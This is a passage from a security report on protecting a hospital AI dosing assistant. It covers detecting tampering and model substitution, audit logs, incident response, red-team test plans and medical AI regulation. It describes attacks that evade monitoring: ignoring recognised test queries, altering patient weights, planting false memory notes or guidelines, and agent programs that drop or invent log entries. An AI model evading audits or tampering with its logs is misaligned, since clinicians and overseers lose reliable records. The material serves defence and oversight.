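If the attacker alters one enoxaparin answer in ten at random, each test has a 10 percent chance of catching the change, and the formula again gives 29 tests for 95 percent confidence. A selective attacker can avoid detection by recognising test questions and leaving them alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) both describe this as a tactic to expect from dishonest providers. Of the malicious routers Liu and colleagues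 found, two tampered only under certain conditions, so a short test could have missed the tampering.

The tests should therefore look like ordinary work. Staff can base them on past cases with the identifying details changed and send them from normal accounts at irregular times. They should mark invented patients in the pharmacy system so that nobody dispenses the drug, but keep that note out of anything the assistant reads.

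A test that uses an invented patient can't detect a false weight in a real patient's record, even if the test is perfectly disguised, because it checks only the invented patient's record, which nobody has altered.

### Comparing answers with another model

A hospital that uses an open model through an outside provider can compare the answers with what a genuine copy would be likely to write. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does this from the text alone. The genuine copy calculates how surprising each token of an answer is, meaning how low a probability it would have given that token. The method then computes

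*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

If an answer's expected surprise is 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and its actual surprise is 90, then *z* is 3.75. The audit counts the answers with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest service would produce. Before counting, it adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how much a model varies its wording, because honest providers choose different temperatures, which shifts the surprise of all the answers together.

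In tests on 26 apparently honest services, the audit's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. At that rate, a weekly audit would produce three or four false alarms a year. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the genuine answers with answers from cheaper models, a 200-question audit detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Such an audit cost less than 16 cents.

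At 5 percent substitution, the audit's detection rate ranged from 0 to 96 percent, depending on the models and settings. Even with 400 questions, it failed to detect 10 percent substitution when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The audit would probably also miss an attacker who changes one number in an otherwise genuine answer, since one surprising token adds little to the total in a long answer.

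Comparing a model with a different vendor's model doesn't require a genuine copy, but different models often disagree for reasons other than tampering. Abtahi notes that expert radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5 percent of cases, and proposes measuring how often the models normally disagree, then watching for departures from that rate. A sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients, a cluster of disagreements in time, or disagreement concentrated on one kind of decision would be suspicious. If models of different designs agree with one another but not with their own older versions, medical practice has probably changed, but if one vendor's model departs from the rest, that model deserves investigation.

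If two models normally disagree on 4 percent of answers, the hospital would expect 1,200 disagreements in a month of 30,000 answers, give or take about 34. The attack adds about 29, which is within that normal variation. Among the month's 300 enoxaparin answers, the hospital would expect 12 disagreements, give or take about 3, and the attack raises that to about 41. This method is untested, and it would fail completely if both models received the same false weight.

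### Tracking averages over time

Drift statistics compare this month's inputs and answers with earlier ones. For example, the hospital might track the average dose of enoxaparin. With 300 doses a month and a standard deviation of 18 mg, the monthly average typically varies by about 1 mg by chance. Raising 30 of the doses by 27 mg each would raise the average by 2.7 mg, a change worth investigating.

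An attacker can avoid causing drift by lowering some doses while raising others. Swapping two patients' weights, for example, harms both patients but leaves the average unchanged. Legitimate changes, such as a new clinic with heavier patients or a revised guideline, also cause drift.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), written for US hospitals, suggests watching for a jump in how often clinicians override the system's advice. Overrides are easy to count, and tracking them catches some errors that no average would reveal. But in the trial of 225 physicians described earlier, most of those who made harmful decisions noticed nothing unusual, so a steady override rate is weak evidence that the system is working properly.

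### Logs that expose later changes

After an alarm, investigators need a record of what the assistant received and how it answered. An attacker has a reason to edit that record. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this old technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry has a number *i*, contents *dᵢ* and a hash

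*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *i*, *dᵢ*).

For the hospital, it would work like this.

1. The server writes an entry for each answer, with the time, the user, the full model input and the reply.
2. It hashes that entry together with the previous entry's hash and stores the result.
3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to a place that the hospital's own administrators can't alter, such as write-once storage or an outside auditor.
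4. To verify the log, a program recomputes every hash from the first entry onward and compares the results with the outside copies.

Suppose entry 412 contains the false weight of 85 kg, and the attacker changes it to 58 to hide what happened. The hash stored with entry 412 no longer matches its contents. An attacker with full control of the server can recompute that hash and all the later ones, so the log passes verification again. Only comparing the log with a copy kept outside the server will reveal the change. If the server sends a copy every hour, the attacker can still rewrite entries added since the last copy without being detected.

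Permanent logs are awkward when they contain patient records, because the hospital may have to erase personal data. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive text and stores it separately from the material the hashes cover. The hospital can then erase the text without breaking the hash chain, but investigators lose the text too.

A hospital should decide in advance who may open the log in an emergency, and record each time someone does. Anthropic found that its privacy controls slowed the 2025 investigation because engineers could not freely read the conversations in which users had seen the faults.

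### Reconciling the log with independent records

A hash chain protects the entries in a log, but it doesn't prove that they are true or complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a log of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying a program that runs an AI agent and writes its log. The modified program left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in 14 others. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

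Data can go missing without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left out replies or tool calls in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 such programs and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program.

The remedy is to keep a second log that the agent doesn't control. Dai and colleagues separately logged the traffic between the agent and the model, then compared this log with the agent's own. They treated entries missing from the agent's log as omissions and entries found only there as inventions. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records, far better than any human or AI reader did. With only 84 clean records, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.5 percent, or 35 false alarms a day for the hospital's assistant.

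Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of comparing an agent's log with an outside record. The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao treats such a case as undecidable until another record settles it, and recommends naming that record.

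For each enoxaparin order, the hospital can compare the reading stored by the scale, the weight in the model's input, the dose in the model's answer and the dose that the pharmacy received. It should use the saved input, not the patient's current record, because an attacker could change the weight to 85 kg, wait for the dose, and restore the correct weight before the nightly comparison. The hospital should also check pharmacy orders based on the assistant's advice against the log and raise an alarm for any order with no matching entry.

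Attackers can still escape detection if they control both records or if the second is a copy of the first. If a nurse types the weight by hand, there may be no scale reading to compare it with.

### Telling tampering from ordinary error

On 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI. VentureBeat quotes xAI as saying that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed because false claims about "white genocide" appeared in answers to unrelated questions, and the problem lasted a few hours. xAI said it would publish its prompts, require a review of every change and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not say how the person had obtained access or why nobody had noticed at first. This change was very conspicuous,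 and a prompt that altered one drug's dose would not have caused the same outcry.

Most complaints about an AI system have causes other than tampering, so a hospital that treated every decline in quality as an attack would usually be wrong. In April 2026, after a month of reports that Claude had become worse at coding, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes the company had made to its own products. The model service that other companies' software uses was unaffected.

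Replaying the saved input helps to distinguish tampering from ordinary model error. Suppose the input contains the patient's correct weight, 58 kg, but the doctor saw a dose of 85 mg instead of 58 mg. Staff run the same input 100 times on a verified copy of the approved model, with the same settings. If the copy outputs 58 mg every time, ordinary model error is an unlikely explanation, because even a 3 percent error rate would produce at least one error in 100 runs about 95 percent of the time. Something probably changed the answer or the running model. If the copy sometimes outputs 85 mg, the model itself is at fault, although a model that someone poisoned before approval would behave the same way.

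If the input already contains 85 kg, the model worked correctly and the hospital needs to find out how the weight was entered. If a nurse on duty weighed the patient and reversed two digits, it was probably a mistake. Edits to 14 weights from the same login in one night, or edits made while the login's owner was on holiday, point to an attack. If the log doesn't show the cause, the hospital should record it as unknown, because recording a "typing error" would end the investigation and leave any attacker with access to the system.

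### Responding to the false weight

Suppose a nurse reweighs the patient on Tuesday morning, finds that she weighs 58 kg, and sees that she has already had three 85 mg injections. The nurse should tell her doctor at once, and the doctor should review her before the next injection. The rest of the response can follow this order, whether or not anyone yet knows that the cause was deliberate.

1. Stop or restrict the tool. The hospital switches off dose advice, and doctors calculate doses by hand from a fresh weight. Other functions can continue only if they don't rely on the suspect records. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends building systems so that staff can isolate one component, such as retrieval, and keep a reduced service running.
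2. Preserve evidence. Staff copy the logs, saved inputs, retrieved documents, system prompt, settings and model files before anyone repairs anything. Restarting the server could erase an edit that existed only in memory, so a specialist should capture the memory first. The hospital then cancels any passwords and keys that the attacker may hold.
3. Find the altered point. Investigators compare the saved values along the path and look for the first mismatch. If the scale has 58 kg and the record, the model's input and the answer all reflect 85, the change happened between the scale and the record.
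4. Identify the affected patients. The search covers the whole period from the last reliable check to the shutdown, and every patient whose data the attacker could have changed. Software recalculates each dose from an independent weight. Doses that were too low matter as well, because an undertreated clot can grow.
5. Restore. Staff correct the weights by weighing patients again or from the scale's own records. A backup may already contain the false values. The hospital also closes the route that the attacker used, repeats the original acceptance tests and adds cases from the period of the attack.
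6. Notify. The hospital tells the affected patients, their doctors and the suppliers involved, and makes any reports that the law requires.

Stopping the tool early may warn the attacker, who could then destroy evidence, but leaving it on to watch the attacker would put more patients at risk. Copying a server's memory takes time, and responders may have to cancel a stolen password before the copy is finished. The Health Sector Coordinating Council puts patient safety first when such aims conflict. Its guide also asks hospitals to rehearse working without each critical AI system at least once a year, since staff who have long relied on a tool may no longer do the task well by hand.

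Repairing the data isn't enough if the attacker can return. After attackers used fake job interviews and one of Binance's own AI tools to steal $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). That attack took money and did not alter advice, but the same caution applies to a hospital. If investigators can't tell how far an intruder got, they should rebuild the assistant's servers from signed files and keep dose advice switched off until the reconciliation has run cleanly for several days.

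## Judging whether the protection is adequate

A hospital has to decide whether an assistant is safe enough when buying it, and again before switching dose advice back on after an incident. The answer depends on which decisions the assistant influences and who can reach its data, so a supplier's list of security features isn't enough to decide. The hospital can work out the answer from the nine points on the data path.

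### A test plan for the hospital assistant

At each point, the security team writes down the worst decision an attacker could cause there, the access the attacker would need, the main control, a test of whether that control works, and the risk that remains. Starting with the decision keeps the test concrete. For example, the team can change an invented patient's weight from 58 to 85 kg in a copy of the system and see whether an order for 85 mg reaches the pharmacy. The team learns more from this test than from someone's assurance that the records are protected.

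| Point | Worst decision | Access needed | Main control | Test | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doctor's device | 85 mg, after a false reweighing in the question | A malicious extension or other malware | Browser profile without extensions | Try to install a harmless extension that rewrites questions | Malware outside the browser |
| 2. Network | None directly, but an eavesdropper learns the subject | The ward's Wi-Fi or an internet provider | TLS, with answers sent whole | Offer the software a false certificate; compare packet sizes with the text | Total length and timing |
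| 3. Intermediary | Wrong doses for every patient | Control of the gateway | The hospital's own gateway, promptly updated | Alter a question inside the gateway and see whether the comparison with the record raises an alarm | An attacker who also controls the comparison |
| 4. Records | 85 mg for a 58 kg patient | An ordinary staff login | Comparison with earlier weights, then a new weighing | Change the weight in one step, then in four steps of 10 percent | Changes too small to trigger a weighing |
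| 5. Retrieved documents | 87 mg, from a false guideline | Write access to the collection, or a letter the assistant reads | Approved documents and the pharmacist's dose table | Add a false guideline, then a letter with the same false dose | Advice that no table covers |
| 6. Memory and system prompt | Amoxicillin despite a penicillin allergy | A letter the assistant reads, or write access to the database | Allergies read from the hospital's record; signed prompts | Plant a "ruled out" note; restore an old signed prompt | A false allergy record |
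| 7. Model | A patient with chest pain stays at home | The training data, or control of the server | Signed model files; a second clinician for disputed calls | Change one byte of a model file and try to load it | A fault trained into the approved model |
| 8. Answer | 85 mg instead of 58 mg | Control of the gateway | Recalculation of the dose | Change the dose inside the gateway | Altered advice that no formula can check |
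| 9. Screen and decision | The doctor accepts any of the above | None beyond the earlier points | Source values beside the dose | Show staff altered cases in a simulation and count how many they catch | Haste and habit |

A supplier's written statement is the weakest evidence for any row. A setting that hospital staff have seen themselves is stronger, and a test on the hospital's own installation is stronger still. The intercepted CT scan showed that data can be readable even when TLS is on. If the team has no evidence for a row, it should treat that point as unprotected.

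Someone also has to accept the risks in the last column. Security staff can judge how hard an attack would be, but a senior clinician can better judge how much harm a wrong dose or a missed heart attack would do.

### How to spend a small budget

Nobody knows how often attackers alter hospital data, so the team would have to invent numbers to rank the points by probability. It can instead estimate how many people have the access each attack needs, and how many points each control covers. Hundreds of ward staff may be able to edit a patient's weight, and anyone can send a letter, but far fewer people can rewrite a model in a server's memory.

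Suppose the hospital has 40 days of staff time. The figures below are rough, but the order matters more than the exact number of days.

| Order | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recalculate every weight-based dose from the record and the pharmacist's table, and block mismatches | 12 |
| 2 | Flag large or unexplained weight changes and require a new weighing | 5 |
| 3 | Open the assistant only in a browser profile without extensions | 2 |
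| 4 | Restrict who can change prompts, memory and guidelines, and read allergies from the record | 8 |
| 5 | Save every model input and answer where the assistant's administrators can't edit them | 7 |
| 6 | Run the nine tests and practise a shift without the assistant | 6 |

The first two items are at the top of the list because together they take 17 days' work and protect the enoxaparin dose against most of the attacks in the test plan.

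These measures do not protect the chest-pain advice. If the hospital can't afford a second clinician for disputed cases, it should switch that advice off, which costs almost nothing. Attestation and signed answers can wait, because both depend on suppliers. A power company would start with a different measure, probably an independent meter on its most heavily loaded lines.

### Why passing a fixed set of attacks says little

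Suppose a supplier reports that its assistant blocked all 200 attacks in a standard test set. Even if those attacks were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true success rate of attacks could still be 1.5 percent, by the sampling formula used earlier for reviewing answers. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 new attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, which may be enough to plant a lasting false note in the assistant's memory.

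Real attackers also choose their attacks deliberately. They study what the defence blocks, keep what nearly worked and change the rest. The policy gate described earlier worked perfectly until the attacker learned its rules, and a redesigned attack also got past the memory warnings on one model.

In a more useful test, skilled people try to achieve a specific goal, such as getting an order for 85 mg to the pharmacy for a 58 kg test patient without raising an alarm. They should know how the defences work, including the 10 percent limit on weight changes, and be free to revise their approach after each failure. The hospital learns more from finding out that they succeeded in three days with a nurse's login than from finding out that the assistant blocked 98 percent of attacks. Once the weakness is repaired, the testers try again. Staff should add every successful attack to a standard set and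 rerun the whole set after each update, since an update can break a defence that used to work.

If the testers fail, they have shown only that they couldn't succeed in the time they had. The hospital can rely more on controls that don't depend on the attacker's wording. For example, if a database account can only add rows to one table, it can't rewrite the system prompt, however a request is worded. The testers then have to confirm that the permission is set correctly and look for another way in.

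Abtahi favours designs that let software check their outputs against fixed rules. One example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements, so a tampered model that produced impossible anatomy would be easy to spot. Software can check a dose in a similar way if the dose has its own data field and the rule compares it with the patient's weight.

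### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they need measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Suppliers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

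The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a planted instruction is clearly an input designed to cause a mistake. It is harder to say whether the article covers an insider who edits a patient's weight. That person may be authorised to use the record system and exploits no flaw in the AI system, so a supplier could argue that the hospital is responsible.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients and safety components in electricity supply. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, they start on 2 August 2028. A dosing assistant sold in the EU would probably be a medical device that needs such an assessment. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into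 force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the delay gives businesses more time but doesn't materially reduce the work.

Some systems may be exempt from these duties for years. If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A hospital could therefore buy an assistant in 2030 that nobody has assessed under Article 15. The exemption ends when the supplier changes the design significantly. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count, but the hospital should get the supplier's view in writing.

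The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. Software used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that advises on stock orders is therefore excluded, while one that warns a grid operator about overloaded lines probably qualifies. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must also specify where existing product law gives equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act, so the duties for medical devices may still change.

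### What US law requires

US rules depend on whether the software is a medical device. FDA replaced its decision-support guidance twice in January 2026, and the current version is dated 29 January. Software for clinicians is not a device if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or continuous signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as records, test results and guidelines.
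- It offers recommendations without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
- It lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The enoxaparin assistant could meet all four. It proposes a single dose, but FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. Small changes could make the assistant a device, such as letting it read CT scans, advise patients directly, or draw on sources that nobody can verify, which would include much of the open web. Advice on urgent chest pain would probably make it a device too, because the decision is time-critical.

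Section 524B of the US device law usually applies if the assistant is a device that can connect to the internet. It requires the maker to have a plan for handling security flaws found after sale and to give FDA a list of the device's software components. FDA issued its current advice on meeting these duties, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), on 3 February, replacing the June 2025 version. The recommendations are non-binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), although section 524B is law.

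The same dosing assistant, with the same weaknesses, could therefore be a high-risk medical device in Europe and fall outside device cybersecurity law in the United States.

### What voluntary guidance adds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in March 2025. The taxonomy covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, prompt injection and attacks on privacy, along with the limits of known defences. A security team can use it to check its test plan for missing attacks, but it doesn't set a threshold for adequate protection.

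NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. One of the profile's three parts covers securing the AI systems an organisation uses. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, gives power grids that use AI to balance loads as one example. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, and NIST planned a full public draft for 2026, so a supplier that claims to follow the profile should say which version it means.

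In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), together with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published guidance on securing the data that AI systems learn from and use. They recommend recording where data came from, checking hashes, signing approved changes and limiting access. For the hospital, this guidance is the most directly useful of the voluntary documents on records and guidelines.

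CISA, its Australian counterpart and other allied agencies followed in December 2025 with principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks, consider whether AI suits the task, test and govern it, keep people in charge, and have a safe fallback. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The principles matter most to the power company but also apply to a hospital's ventilation and electricity supply.

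| Document | Whom it binds | Main points on the data path |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Suppliers of high-risk systems in the EU, once the duties start | Inputs (1, 4–6), model (7) and answer (8) |
| Section 524B and FDA's cybersecurity guidance | The law binds makers of internet-capable devices; the guidance binds nobody | The device's own software and connections (mainly 2, 3, 7 and 8) |
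| FDA's decision-support guidance | Nobody, but it shows how FDA reads the law | Records and sources (4, 5) and the clinician's review (9) |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Nobody | Inputs (1, 4–6) and model (7) |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nobody | All points, in general terms |
| AI data security guidance | Nobody | Network (2), records and documents (4, 5), and training data (7) |
| Principles for operational technology | Nobody | Sensor data (4), network connections (2, 3) and the human decision (9) |

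### Whether existing cybersecurity rules are enough

Abtahi argues that existing rules are inadequate. The FDA's approach to AI devices focuses on gradual loss of performance, and neither the EU AI Act nor EU medical device law specifically requires makers to test their systems against deliberate attacks. Ordinary defences also do little against insiders who poison training data. Abtahi wants regulators to require tests for poisoning before sale, monitoring afterwards and reports of suspected manipulation.

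However, there is a reasonable case for building on existing security practices and rules. Many of the incidents described earlier began with familiar weaknesses, such as an SQL injection at McKinsey and stolen release credentials at LiteLLM. US hospitals already have to protect electronic patient records from improper alteration under the HIPAA Security Rule. NIST's Barbara Cuthill, quoted by ExecutiveGov, presents the Cyber AI Profile as a way for organisations to "augment what they are already doing". EU lawmakers go further in the 2026 amendment, which allows an AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, to count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements too.

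That shortcut applies only as far as the product's formal declaration covers those requirements. It also doesn't apply to the dosing assistant if the assistant is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes such devices.

Abtahi's criticism of the AI Act is partly too strong, since Article 15 names data poisoning and requires measures against it where appropriate. But the article sets no test or minimum result, and the standards meant to supply them are late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds shortcomings in the Act's provisions. Abtahi's scenarios are hypothetical, so they are not evidence that hospitals following today's rules have come to harm.

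Privacy law is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Abtahi acknowledges that HIPAA and the EU's GDPR both allow some security monitoring, and describes the difficulties of comparing patients' records as operational. By March 2027, the European Commission must adopt detailed rules for the European Health Data Space, which will connect health data from about 450 million people. Abtahi wants those rules to include protection against poisoning.

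Proposals also differ on who should act. Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary NIST frameworks and government-led test attacks for the most advanced models, while Abtahi wants mandatory tests for medical AI. Existing rules seem adequate for a hospital's passwords, encryption and updates, if someone follows them. They are much weaker on whether the system's advice stays correct when an attacker has valid access, so the hospital has to demand evidence of this itself.

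### Questions to put to a supplier

An adequate answer gives the hospital something it can check. "We use industry-standard encryption" is inadequate because it leaves out who can read the text between connections.

| Question | An adequate answer |
|---|---|
| Which companies handle our questions or answers unencrypted? | A complete list, including subcontractors, with notice before it changes |
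| Which model answers, and how would we know if it changed? | A fixed version, advance notice of changes, and attestation or test answers we can compare |
| Can we see everything the model received for a given answer? | Yes, including records, passages, memory and system prompt, in a form we can export |
| Who can change the system prompt, memory or document collection? | Named roles, a second person's approval and a history of every change |
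| Who has tried to defeat your defences while knowing how they work? | A dated report of the testers' access, time, successful attacks and repairs |
| How many ordinary answers do your detectors flag? | A rate from similar work, with the share of attacks caught at the same setting |
| What happens if a safety check crashes? | The system withholds the advice and alerts someone, and the supplier demonstrates this |
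| Do you sign answers? | Yes, with a list of what the signature covers, or a plain no and another control |
| Which software components do you use, and how fast do you fix flaws? | A machine-readable list, a deadline for urgent fixes and a named contact |
| Is this a medical device or a high-risk AI system? | Written reasoning for each country, with the version of the rules used |
| When would you tell us about a suspected intrusion? | A deadline in hours, written into the contract, with a duty to preserve logs |

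A supplier can be acceptable even if it lacks one of the protections. Few providers digitally sign their answers, for example, but the hospital can recalculate doses instead. It is more serious if a supplier won't show what the model received, because the hospital couldn't investigate a wrong answer. In that case, the hospital should restrict the assistant to work that staff can check from another source.

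Hospitals that build their own assistants should ask their developers the same questions. Abtahi warns that internal teams often do less security testing than large vendors and still depend on outside models, software and cloud services.

A hospital in the EU that turns a general chatbot into a dosing tool may also take on a supplier's legal duties. The original supplier would normally have to share technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing. But under the EU's amended rules, it is exempt if it has clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The hospital should read the chatbot's terms of use before building on it.
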